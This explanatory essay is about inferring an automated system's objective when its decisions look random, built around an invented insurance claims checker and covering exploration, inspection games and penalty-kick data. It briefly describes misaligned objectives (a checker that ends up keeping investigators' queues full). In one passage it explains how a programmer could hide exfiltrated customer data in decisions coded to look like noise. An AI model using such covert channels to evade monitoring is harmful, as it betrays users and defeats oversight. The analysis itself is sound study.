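# Inferring an automated system's objective when its outcomes look random

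## What a system's objective is and when its outcomes look random

Inferring an automated system's objective means working out what its behaviour aims at by observing what it does. Outsiders often have to rely on behaviour because the code may be secret or consist of millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret, and the documentation describes the intended objective, which may not be the actual one. Inference is easy when the behaviour has a visible pattern. For example, anyone who watches a thermostat for a day can tell that it holds the room near a certain temperature. It is much harder when the behaviour varies with no pattern the observer can find.

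In an invented example, an insurer runs a program, the claims checker, that reads each incoming claim and either sends it to a human investigator or approves it for payment. An outside observer logs several thousand decisions and finds that the program sends 30% of claims to an investigator. The rate stays near 30% when the observer groups the claims by size, type of damage, region or day of the week. Even when two drivers in the same town claim the same sum for a cracked windscreen, one gets a call from an investigator and the other is paid by Friday. The observer wants to work out what the program is for.

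### Explanations that fit the log

The most mundane possibility is that the program uses information the observer lacks. The insurer may feed it each claimant's history, the repair garage's record and the time stamp in the photograph, and the program may apply a fixed rule to them. It would then decide the same claim the same way every time, but its decisions would look random to an observer whose log omits those inputs.

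The program's choices may also look random because it is still learning. It can't find out whether a kind of claim tends to be false unless investigators look at some claims of that kind, so it picks a sample for them to check. An observer can learn little from these picks about which claims it will choose later. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a paper on what it would take to ascribe intent to software, points out that a program explores to discover what an action leads to, so it is hard to argue that it intended the result.

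A program meant to deter fraud would produce the same log. If its checks followed a visible pattern, it would deter less fraud, because dishonest claimants could work out which claims go unchecked and file claims of that kind. Checking 30% of all claims at random prevents this. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, which means deliberately choosing actions at random so that an opponent cannot predict them.

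The outcomes may also look random because the program's estimates are imprecise. The program compares the cost of an investigation with the money it might save, and when the two amounts are close, small errors can change the decision. If this is the explanation, decisions should be more consistent for claims where one amount is much larger than the other, though an observer may see few such claims if the amounts are close in most cases.

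Companies also give one program two conflicting goals. The fraud department wants to catch false claims, the customer department wants honest claimants paid within the week, and each has adjusted the program to favour its own goal. Which goal prevails on a given claim may depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the queue that morning.

The program may also be faulty, in either of two ways that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes. A system that trades shares to make money, and loses money because it misjudged a stock, has the objective its designers wanted but fails at it. Misaligned behaviour, in the essay's sense, comes from a problem with the objective itself, and looks more like success at something the designers did not want. A claims checker that misreads sums because of a bad update fails in the same way as the trading system. One whose objective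 has become keeping the investigators' queue full, whatever the claims contain, is misaligned, though the observer's log could look the same in both cases.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since a program might be both learning and deterring fraud. The lack of pattern is a direct clue to the objective if the program is deterring fraud. It is no clue if the program is following a rigid rule based on hidden information, because the outcomes then look random only because the observer's log lacks that information.

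### Policy, utility function and noise model

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write π(check | s) for the probability that the claims checker checks a claim of kind s, and P(s) for the share of incoming claims that are of that kind. The overall rate of checking is then an average:

rate = Σₛ P(s) · π(check | s)

Many policies check 30% of claims. A program that tosses a weighted coin for each claim has π = 0.3 for every claim. A program that checks three claims in ten for fixed reasons has π = 1 for those three and π = 0 for the other seven.

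Randomness can therefore sit in the actions, when π lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the same claim could go either way. It can sit in the environment, meaning the mix of claims that arrive and whatever follows a decision: a hailstorm brings in a thousand roof claims, or an investigator looks at a false claim and finds nothing wrong with it. Or it can sit in the observer's knowledge. The observer sees only part of each claim, call it o, and so records

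P(check | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) · π(check | s)

Even if π is always 0 or 1, this can equal 0.3 for every o in the log. That happens when the deciding details occur equally often in each group that the observer can tell apart.

A utility function is a hypothesis about why a system behaves as its policy describes. It gives outcomes a score, and the hypothesis is that the system maximises that score. A utility function that scores single steps is usually called a reward function. For the claims checker, the function might subtract £80 for each investigation and the full sum for each false claim that the program pays. If investigators always spot a false claim, the best policy under that function is to investigate whenever the probability of fraud times the sum claimed exceeds £80. For a £400 windscreen claim, this means whenever the probability is above 20%.

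*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an exact condition for such a function to capture what the insurer wants. The designer prefers some policies to others based on the histories they lead to. A reward function captures the designer's goal if it ranks every pair of policies as the designer does, so that π₁ is at least as good as π₂ by reward exactly when it is at least as good by the designer's preference. The designer's histories may contain more than the system ever observes. For example, a year after the program passes a claim, an insurer may learn from the police that it was false.

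A utility function determines which action is best, and a system that always takes the best action treats identical claims identically, unless actions tie exactly. If the log contains identical claims with different outcomes, the observer also needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how a system's actions depart from the best ones for its objective. In one noise model, the system errs at a constant rate whatever the stakes. In another, called Boltzmann choice, an action's probability rises exponentially with its utility, so mistakes that lose more utility are rarer.

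An observer's assumption about why outcomes vary can determine which objective they infer. Suppose a program handles identical windscreen claims at random, with a 30% chance of checking each one and a 70% chance of paying it. An observer who assumes the checks are mistakes will conclude that the objective favours paying and that the program errs 30% of the time. An observer who assumes the mixture is deliberate will conclude that the objective favours a 30% chance of checking over always checking or always paying. The two observers have the same log but disagree about whether the checks serve the objective or work against it.

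### Four senses of "objective"

"What the behaviour aims at" is good enough for casual use, but it runs together four things that can differ.

- The intended objective is what the designers wanted from the system.
- The specified objective is the quantity that they built or trained the system to maximise.
- The predictive objective is the one that best predicts the system's behaviour when an observer ascribes it to the system. Nothing inside the system need correspond to it.
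- The represented objective is whatever stands for a goal inside the system and steers its actions, such as a stored target temperature or a learned pattern of numbers.

Designers would like all four to coincide. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the operator of an AI system has to determine what goal to pursue, convey it to the system, and have the system translate it correctly into actions. A mistake at any of these steps can make the system behave differently from what the operator intended. Determining the goal is hard because human goals are often vague and people cannot always put them into words. If the operator chooses too narrow a goal, the system may have unintended effects, such as the increased political polarisation in one of the paper's examples.

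*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) gives a simple example of trouble at the conveying stage. Designers want a self-driving car to drive safely and encode this as always giving way, so the car never turns at a busy junction. The intended objective is a safe journey to the passenger's destination, but the specified objective is to give way. Someone who has watched the car only at that junction and doesn't know its rules will predict its behavior best by assuming that it aims to stay where it is, and will be wrong on the first empty road. Internally, the car may represent the distance to each approaching vehicle but nothing that corresponds to safety.

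Designers cannot always understand even the specified objective, though somebody wrote it down. Some image generators learn from a second network, the discriminator, which tries to distinguish their output from real pictures. Its classifications serve as the generator's objective. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes an objective of this kind as changing over time and "meaninglessly complex to the programmer", although it trains the generator very well.

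The notion of a represented objective is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that goals are whatever predicts behaviour, which would make the predictive sense the basic one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) leans towards the same view. It divides tests for goals into behavioural ones and mechanistic ones, which look inside the system. Its example of a mechanistic test is work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from sparse or dense training signals. They claimed that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness (the degree to which the pursuit of some objective explains behaviour). Such a classifier could work perfectly and still detect only the type of training, so using it to detect goals requires assuming beforehand that sparse signals produce them. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot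 be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

That seems too strong for simple systems. A thermostat's stored temperature is a represented objective by any reasonable definition, because changing the number changes the temperature at which the thermostat keeps the room. The paper's doubt is much more convincing for a large neural network, where nobody knows in advance which numbers to change.

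In an extreme version of the claims checker, only one of the four senses of "objective" applies, and that objective belongs to the insurer rather than the program. Suppose the program's entire code draws a random number between 0 and 1 and orders a check if the number is below 0.3. The insurer installed it to deter fraud, and it may do that well. But the program maximises nothing, its code contains nothing that represents fraud, and ascribing an aim to it predicts its next decision no better than a weighted coin does. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* requires, as a minimum for having an aim, that an agent prefer at least one state over others, and this program has no such preference.

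### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), thought that observers should stop asking about intentions. In his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, he put forward the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, abbreviated POSIWID. In a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called the maxim a bald fact and a better place to start than "the familiar attributions of good intention". The newsletter essay *POSIWID* quotes this passage and a related remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do "what it constantly fails to do".

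The maxim is strongest as a rule for observers that assumes nothing about what designers secretly want. In cybernetics, according to Quality Digest, an observer selects the variables that make up "the system" and assigns its purpose, and different observers draw its boundaries differently. Beer's example was a car company that met demand for spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company might have seen this as a system for tying up as little capital as possible in parts, while Beer saw a system for not supplying them. Neither description requires anyone to admit to that purpose. Both are useful because the behaviour is constant, so an observer who expects it to continue will usually be right, and will be right more often than one who relies on the company's brochure.

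*POSIWID* adds a reason to expect purposes that nobody chose. When systems are subject to selection, the ones that remain are those whose behavior helps them survive. On this view, the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, and the grain people eat is a by-product. The same could happen to the claims checker. If the insurer replaces every version that draws complaints, after a few rounds it will have a program that draws few complaints, regardless of what anyone meant the program to do about fraud.

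In *Systems* (2024), Anil Dash recommends a bolder version of the maxim, starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely the ones it was designed to produce and that the machine is "never broken". This version makes a claim about what the designer intended rather than describing what an observer sees, and it is much easier to attack.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025 with a list of absurd purposes it seems to imply. Aashish Reddy reproduces the list in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* before answering it. A cancer hospital's purpose would be to cure two thirds of its patients, and the Ukrainian army's would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia. The British government's purpose would be to announce a controversial sentencing policy, hold out against protests for a while and then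 give in. The New York bus system's purpose would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

Alexander gives more ordinary explanations for these cases. Cancer is hard to cure, the army faces an enemy that also wants to win, factions with different ideas take turns in government, and the exhaust is a side effect of moving passengers. He also points out that, under the maxim, the purpose of a losing army would be to lose. Similarly, the insurer may check 30% of claims because it has only enough investigators for that many, or because two departments have competing aims for the program.

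In his reply, Reddy mostly concedes the hospital and army examples, because both institutions face hard constraints and some patients would die even in an optimally designed hospital. He argues that the maxim works where a system's own incentives produce the outcome and a different structure would change it. His example is the Civil Service. Its leaders may see it as a driver of rapid change, but it rewards caution and slowness, so what it does is the best approximation to its purpose.

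Alexander answered that "purpose" is a synonym for "goal", so no special vocabulary is needed to say that the Civil Service has the goal of rapid change and that perverse incentives defeat it. Reddy disagrees, arguing that goals depend on the mental states of individuals, whereas purposes belong to systems. If the founders wanted one thing, the present leaders want another and the staff want promotion, it is unclear whose goals would count. People also readily say that a bird's wings are for flying, although nobody designed them.

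Beer, Alexander and Reddy disagree mostly about which sense of "objective" the word "purpose" should carry. Beer meant the predictive objective. Alexander means the intended one, so he doesn't count a hospital's failures against its purpose. Reddy is close to Beer, but he wants to base the prediction on how the system works inside, including what it rewards, so that it also covers circumstances nobody has observed yet. He treats outcomes as a shortcut when analysing the inner workings would take too long.

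Participants in the debate sometimes switch between senses of "purpose". In a follow-up post, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), Alexander reported his readers' most popular defence of the phrase, which was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it alone, one should consider that some hidden purpose, at which it succeeds, matters more. This defence turns a maxim about behaviour into a claim about the intentions of whoever is in charge. Alexander agreed that one should consider the possibility but still objected to the phrase. He also used the predictive sense himself when he argued that an observer who assumes Iranian intelligence's purpose is to keep Israeli agents out, a job at which it often fails, will predict its behaviour better than an observer who may not use that hypothesis.

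A persistent outcome is evidence of what the people in charge intend to the extent that they could have changed it and did not. This test is based on Reddy's distinction between incentives and constraints. If the insurer could change the check rate by editing one number and has left it alone for five years, the 30% rate is decent evidence that the insurer is content with it. If 30% is all that its investigators can handle, the rate mostly reflects the staffing budget.

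Neither reading helps much with the program itself. Taken literally, Beer's maxim implies that the claims checker is for checking 30% of claims, which repeats the problem with the cancer hospital example. Reddy quotes a founding paper of cybernetics, by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, on the behavioural approach, which studies an object's output and how that output relates to the input. A thermostat's purpose is plain because the heating comes on when the room cools. The difficulty with the claims checker is that the observer knows its output, a rate, but has not yet found any input to which it responds.

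## Finding where the randomness comes from

The first job is to look for an input to which the claims checker responds. A steady overall rate is weak evidence that there is none, because the total can conceal large differences between groups. Suppose a quarter of the claims are large and the program checks 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. The overall rate is then

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

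which is exactly what a weighted coin would give. Splitting the log by claim size would expose the difference immediately. It would also be a good clue to the predictive objective, since a program that checks large claims three times as often as small ones probably has something to do with the money at stake.

### Looking for hidden structure

The observer of the claims checker has already split the log by claim size, type of damage, region and day of the week, and found that the program checks about 30% of claims in every group. There could still be a pattern that these groups are too broad to reveal. Perhaps claims above £1,000 need a receipt, some people stay just under the limit, and the program therefore checks every claim between £950 and £1,000. If 2% of small claims fall in that band and the program checks 30% of the others, it checks 31.4% of small claims overall, which is close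 enough to 30% that the observer may miss the difference.

Details may also matter only in combination. Suppose half the customers are new, half of each kind use a garage that the insurer has approved, and the program checks their claims at these rates:

| | Approved garage | Other garage |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | 10% | 50% |
| Old customer | 50% | 10% |

The rate averages 30% for both new and old customers, and for both approved and unapproved garages. An observer who checks one detail at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they change the rate by a factor of five.

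A log with 20 recorded details has 190 pairs of details and 1,140 sets of three, so it makes sense to search them with software. The usual method is to fit a flexible model, such as a collection of decision trees, to half the log and test whether it predicts the other half better than a forecast of 30% for every claim. Testing on separate data is essential because a flexible model will fit some pattern in any data used to train it.

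The order of the decisions can contain structure too. A simple way to look for it is to count runs, which are unbroken series of the same decision. Check, check, pass, check contains three runs. If n₁ checks and n₂ passes come in random order, the expected number of runs is

1 + 2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

A random log of 100 decisions with 30 checks has an average of 43 runs, or unbroken stretches of the same decision, and about 95% of such logs have between 35 and 51. A program that checks 30% of claims but orders the checks whenever the investigators' queue is short will bunch them together and produce fewer runs. One that checks the same share but never checks two claims in a row will produce about 60.

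### How many claims the observer needs

A gap between two groups can be real or it can be luck, and the observer needs enough claims to tell which. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true check rates in two groups of n claims each. The gap between the observed rates varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true rates are equal, this happens in one log out of 20. The observer also wants the test to notice a real gap most of the time, and the convention is 80% power, meaning that it detects the gap in four logs out of five. For that, the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

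n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 30% and 35%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

so the observer needs about 1,370 claims in each group. The gap between 60% and 20% is so wide that 20 claims per group are enough. A gap of a single point, between 30% and 31%, takes about 33,000 per group, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

These figures limit what the observer can learn from the log. If it holds 5,000 decisions, the observer will probably be able to detect a five-point difference between two equal halves. If the decisions are split evenly among 20 regions, each region has only 250, and comparing two regions will reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. The true rates could therefore vary quite a lot between regions even if the observed rate is near 30% in every one.

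Testing more splits also produces more false alarms. An observer who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a log with no structure has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Using the 0.25% level for each test reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of claims needed to distinguish rates of 30% and 35% to about 2,600 per group. Retesting a suspicious split on new claims is usually easier, if the insurer is still processing them.

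### What tests for randomness cannot prove

Even if the observer tries everything and finds no structure, the decisions may still follow a fixed rule. A weighted coin can produce any sequence of checks and passes, and a fixed rule can also reproduce any finite log exactly, even if the rule is just a list of the decisions. No log, however long, can therefore exclude either the coin or the fixed rule.

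Each statistical test compares one feature of the log, such as the rate in a group or the number of runs, with what a coin would produce. A log that passes is unlikely to contain a large pattern of that kind, but it might contain any number of other kinds. For example, most programs that need random numbers use a generator that computes them from a starting value, the seed. The numbers pass the standard tests, yet anyone who knows the method and the seed can predict them all. If the claims checker decides this way, its decisions look random to an observer but follow a fixed rule for anyone who has the seed, so the insurer has a good reason to keep the seed secret.

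A short rule that correctly predicts 5,000 decisions is overwhelming evidence of structure, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place. Mathematicians define the randomness of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they have proved that no general method can compute that length. The observer therefore can't rule out a hidden rule just by searching more thoroughly.

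A log might even look random because it is full of information. Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The physical limits of communication*, start from Claude Shannon's measure of the average information in a message,

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the sender transmits message i. This is largest when all messages are equally likely. A stream of messages coded to achieve the maximum is white noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. The reason is easiest to see in English, which is far from efficient. The letter after a q is nearly always u, so the u carries almost no information, and an efficient code would leave it out. Every regularity that would help an outsider to guess the next symbol is a similar waste, and once the code has removed them all there is nothing left for the outsider to find.

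Lachmann and colleagues extend the argument to radio and light. If the average energy per message is fixed, the most informative transmission has the same spectrum as the radiation from a warm object. They argue that an observer would not find a pattern within any band of frequencies either, because a pattern would mean that the coding was less than optimal.

A dishonest programmer could similarly use the claims checker's decisions to smuggle out customer data. If the check rate is held at 30%, each decision can carry at most 0.88 bits, so a log of 5,000 decisions could hold about 4,400 bits, or 550 characters of plain text. To reach that maximum, the programmer would have to make every decision statistically independent of the others, which would also hide the data best. The program's real purpose would then be smuggling, and no statistical test on the log could show it.

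This is a limiting case and should be of little concern to an observer. Lachmann and colleagues derive the upper limit on efficiency without showing how to reach it, and practical codes usually include some repetition so that the receiver can correct errors. Even so, a lack of visible structure is not evidence that a system has no objective.

### Exploration

A system may also deliberately make random choices, often to learn. Suppose the insurer has one investigator free each hour, and the program decides whether she examines a theft claim or a water damage claim next. Its fixed objective is to catch as many false claims as possible. One in ten theft claims and one in five water damage claims are false, but the program starts without either figure.

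Suppose a program checks claims for fraud, and 10% of theft claims and 20% of water damage claims are false. It checks one of each, and the theft claim happens to be false and the water damage claim honest. A greedy program, which always picks the option with the best record so far, now has a record of 100% for theft and 0% for water damage. As it checks more theft claims, that 100% falls towards 10% but never reaches zero, so the program never checks water damage again and catches half as much fraud as it could. To avoid this, a learner must occasionally take actions that look worse on its current estimates, even though its objective never changes. Researchers call these bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

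The crudest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With a small probability ε the program picks an option at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the best record. With three options and ε = 0.1, it picks the apparent best 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3%. An observer can recognize this method because the random choices fall equally on all options, including ones that have done badly in hundreds of earlier tries. The observer can infer which option the program rates highest from its most common choice, but can learn only the value of ε from the others.

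Thompson sampling directs the exploration better. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of such methods, describes this one, which dates from 1933, as among the oldest. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) defines it as choosing each action with a probability proportional to one's current belief that the action is the best. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the standard procedure for actions that either succeed or fail:

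1. For each action, the program stores a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. It starts with Beta(1, 1), which is flat.
2. It draws one success rate at random from each curve and takes the action with the highest draw.
3. After a success it adds 1 to that action's α, and after a failure it adds 1 to its β. Then it repeats the draw.

An action with little evidence has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its average is poor. Suppose investigators have checked ten claims of each of two kinds, and found three false claims of kind A and two of kind B. The curves are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(3, 9), and they overlap so much that the program picks B about 32% of the time. After 100 checks of each kind, with 30 and 20 false claims, it picks B about 5% of the time. After 1,000 checks of each kind, with 300 and 200 false claims,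 it picks B about once in ten million times.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling picks three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A greedy program would always take the first and give up the chance to learn whether the third is better. Thompson sampling sometimes tries the third, but it leaves the second alone because nothing it could learn there would help. An observer could infer from these frequencies the probability the program currently assigns to each action being best. The frequencies are only indirect evidence of its objective, because two programs with the same objective and different experience would choose with different frequencies.

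Variation caused by exploration shrinks as evidence accumulates. The observer has to look for this within each kind of claim, since the investigators' capacity may hold the overall check rate at 30%. A learning program might begin by checking 30% of every kind and end by checking all claims of some kinds and none of the others, with no change in the overall rate. To detect a fall in the check rate for windscreens from 30% to 20% during the year, the observer needs about 290 windscreen claims from the start of the year and as many from the end.

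Some learners never settle completely. With a fixed ε, the stray choices continue for ever at the same rate. Under Thompson sampling they become rarer, but slowly, because the program tries an option less often as it comes to look worse, and so gathers less evidence about it. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that performs well across all problems of this type must try a worse option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of choices. For success rates of 30% and 20%, that means at least about 90 more trials of the worse option, in the long run, for every tenfold increase in the total. *Online Learning* lists a relative of Thompson sampling that achieves this minimum.

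Variation should also return when there is something new to learn. If the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, a program that explores will treat bicycle claims erratically for a while, even if its decisions about windscreens have long been consistent. This is perhaps the easiest sign to find in an existing log, because it doesn't require the program's whole history. An observer of the claims checker can compare rare kinds of claim with common ones. If the program is as erratic about windscreen claims, after processing thousands of them, as it is about stolen canoes, exploration probably isn't the explanation.

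### Mixed strategies and the inspection game

An opponent gives a program a reason to vary its choices that no amount of evidence removes. Suppose a customer who is thinking of filing a false claim would gain 30 if nobody checks it and lose 70 if an investigator catches him, in some unit that covers money, trouble and disgrace. If the program checks a share p of claims at random, and investigators always recognise a false one, he can expect

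30(1 − p) − 70p = 30 − 100p

This is zero when p = 0.30, so at that rate he is indifferent between cheating and being honest. He does better by cheating if the rate is lower and by being honest if it is higher.

With £80 checks and £400 claims, as in the earlier windscreen example, the insurer breaks even on checking when 20% of claims are false. If more were false, it would want to check every claim, and if fewer were false, it would want to check none.

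No fixed policy is stable here. If the program checks every claim, nobody cheats, and the checks are a waste of money. If it checks none, everybody who is willing to cheat does so. The only stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The program checks 30% of claims at random, and 20% of claims are false. In general,

- check rate = cheat's gain / (cheat's gain + cheat's loss)
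- cheating rate = cost of a check / amount saved by catching a false claim

How often the insurer checks and how often customers cheat each depend on the other side's payoffs. If the insurer finds cheaper investigators, at £40 a check, the equilibrium check rate stays at 30% and the cheating rate halves to 10%. If courts punish fraud more heavily, so that a cheat who is caught loses 120, the check rate falls to 30/150 = 20% and the cheating rate doesn't change.

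This makes it hard to infer the insurer's objective from the log. In equilibrium, the 30% checking rate depends only on the ratio of a cheat's gain to a cheat's loss, which is 3 to 7. A gain of 300 and a loss of 700 would give the same rate as a gain of 3 and a loss of 7. The rate therefore doesn't measure how much the insurer cares about fraud, or show that it considers seven claims in ten not worth checking. The insurer's own costs affect how often customers cheat. Because the program picks claims at random, the share of checks that uncover fraud equals the cheating rate, so an observer who could see the investigators' findings would learn that a check costs a fifth of what a successful one saves.

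*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications that include arms control, pollution and auditing in insurance. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through the case of ticket inspectors on public transport. If the fare is f, the fine for travelling without a ticket is b and checking one passenger costs e, then in equilibrium inspectors check a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b travel without paying. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2% would dodge the fare. Dodgers gain nothing on average, because their fines add up to the fares they avoid. The fines also exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

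Avenhaus took up the problem after Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the city's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. He reports that the rate of inspection in Munich was close to the predicted rate. But because fines covered only about half the cost, each check must have caught about half as many fare dodgers as predicted. Anyone who inferred the cost of a check from the catch rate would have been wrong by a factor of about two. Avenhaus suggests that regular dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could do their job, and that the inspections took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel.

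He adds that inspectors should put more effort where breaking the rules is more profitable. Hidden structure and a mixed strategy can therefore occur together, as in the example of claim sizes at the start of this section. Suppose a cheat loses 70 if caught on a claim of any size. Checking 60% of large claims then makes cheats indifferent if a large false claim gains them 105, and checking 20% of small claims does so if a small one gains them 17.5. The observer would have found a real pattern in the log, and would still be right to think the program chooses at random within each group.

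The inference from cheating rates back to the insurer's costs fails if the insurer can publicly commit to a check rate. In his analysis of arms control, Avenhaus considers an inspector who announces a policy and is sure to stick to it. In equilibrium, the inspected state obeys the rules even when it would do equally well by breaking them. An insurer could likewise commit to checking 30% of claims, the rate at which cheats gain nothing by filing false claims, and could make cheating a losing choice by checking very slightly more. The check rate would still be about 30%, but there would be no fraud, so an observer who applied the equilibrium formula would wrongly conclude that checks cost the insurer nothing.

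### Evidence from penalty kicks

The best-known evidence on whether people behave as the theory predicts comes from football. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks from professional matches, mostly in Spain, Italy and England, between September 1995 and June 2000. Penalties suit this test unusually well because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side without waiting to see where it goes. There are also few options, both players are experts, and the result is known immediately.

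He recorded each kick as going to the kicker's natural side (the keeper's right, for a right-footed kicker) or to the other, weaker side. He counted the rare kicks down the middle as natural, because players told him that they found those equally easy. The scoring rates were:

| | Keeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Keeper dives to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
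| Kick to natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

In equilibrium, keepers should dive to the weaker side at a rate g that gives kickers the same chance of scoring on both sides:

58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g)

This gives g = 25.05/59.66, or 41.99%. The same calculation for kickers, who have to make keepers indifferent, gives 38.54%. The players came very close to both figures.

| Share choosing the weaker side | Predicted | Observed |
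|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers | 41.99% | 42.31% |
| Kickers | 38.54% | 39.98% |

Averages could hide differences between players, so Palacios-Huerta also tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each with at least 30 penalties. If a player mixes between his two options against opponents who are playing their equilibrium mix, both options should succeed equally often. As a group, the 22 kickers scored 81.1% of the time on the weaker side and 82.7% on the natural side. Tests at the 5% level rejected equal success for three of the 42 players, and chance alone would produce about two rejections.

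The theory also requires each choice to be independent of earlier ones, since an opponent could exploit any habit. He checked this with the runs test, which rejected independence at the 5% level for two of the 42 players, again about what chance would produce. One was Alan Shearer, the Newcastle striker, who changed sides too often. His 31 kicks contained 21 runs, where a random order would give about 15. The other, the goalkeeper Angelo Peruzzi, changed too seldom, with 14 runs in 40 penalties where a random order would give about 21. He also tried to predict each player's choices from both players' recent ones, but the predictors taken together were not significant at the 5% level for any player. This is unusual, since people who try to produce random sequences in laboratory experiments generally switch too often, and an earlier study had found that professional tennis players do the same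 when they serve.

The individual tests are weaker than they look, because distinguishing a scoring rate of 80% from one of 90% takes nearly 200 kicks to each side, by the formula given earlier, and no player in the sample took part in more than 50 penalties in total. The joint tests, which combine the players, are stronger. In simulations where the opponents picked the two sides equally often, the joint test rejected equal success with a probability of 0.70 for kickers and 0.92 for goalkeepers.

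*Game Plan* (2020) repeated the analysis on 12,399 penalties from 2011 to 2017 and again found frequencies close to the equilibrium. The fit was worse when it treated left, centre and right as three separate actions. In that equilibrium, kickers would aim for the centre 11.6% of the time and keepers would stay put 17.8% of the time, but the actual figures were 6.1% and 8.9%. The paper concludes that the players aren't playing this three-action game, but they may instead be neglecting the centre. On the paper's figures, a kick down the middle would score about 89% of the time against keepers who dive as often as these did, compared with 82% or 83% for a kick to either side. This assumes that the average kicker would do as well down the middle as the few who aim there. *Stop Guessing* (2025) reports, from the same research, that the best mix also depends on the kicker's style of play. An observer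 therefore has to list the right options, and avoid lumping together players who face different payoffs, before drawing reliable conclusions from the frequencies.

Other professionals mix less well. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found that baseball pitchers throw too many fastballs and American football teams pass too rarely. Choices in both sports showed negative serial correlation, meaning that players switched more often than they would by chance. Kovash and Levitt estimate that better choices could win a baseball team as many as two extra games a year. So the observer can't assume that an opponent's payoffs explain how often it makes each choice, even when the stakes are high and the players are experienced.

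For an automated system, independent choices are only weak evidence of a purpose such as deterring fraud. Footballers find it hard to choose independently, but any program with a random number generator can do it, including one that somebody configured for no good reason. If the claims checker's rate of checking matches the cheats' payoffs, that is much stronger evidence, because a rate set without a purpose could have taken many other values. The observer would need to estimate those payoffs from sources other than the log, such as the sums paid on typical claims and the penalties that courts impose for fraud. Even a good match would be evidence only about the objective the insurer intended, since a program that just checks whether a random number is below 0.3 represents no objective of its own.

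### The signs compared

Feedback control and imprecise choice are hard to identify from frequencies alone. A system under feedback control varies its actions to cancel outside disturbances, while imprecise choice produces more errors when the options are nearly equal. The signs of the other sources are as follows.

| Source of randomness | Sign | What the frequencies reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden inputs | Rates differ once the observer splits the log by the right detail or combination of details | The overall rate reveals only how common the deciding details are; the rates within groups show what the system responds to |
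| Efficiently coded message | None, for anyone without the code | Nothing about the content |
| Epsilon-greedy exploration | Occasional choices spread evenly over all options, at a constant rate unless designers lower ε | The commonest choice shows what the system rates highest; the rest show only ε |
| Thompson sampling | Variation within each kind of case shrinks as evidence accumulates, and returns for new kinds | At first, the system's estimates of which option is best; later, the best option for its objective |
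| Mixed strategy | Choices are independent and stay variable, at a rate that fits the opponent's payoffs | The ratio of the opponent's gain to the opponent's loss; the system's own costs affect how the opponent behaves |

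## Disturbing the system to see what it keeps steady

A feedback control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. When it works well, its outcomes can look random because it has removed any pattern it could predict, leaving only the unpredictable part. To find out what such a system controls, the observer usually has to disturb it and see whether it counteracts the disturbance.

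### Why good control leaves random-looking outcomes

Take a room with a heater. Let x(t) be the gap between the room's temperature and the target at hour t, and u(t) the heater's adjustment. Let w(t+1) be whatever nobody could have foreseen in the next hour, such as an open door. Then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where a is the share of a gap that lasts into the next hour if the heater makes no adjustment. To keep the numbers simple, measure variance in units of the variance of w, so that w has variance 1.

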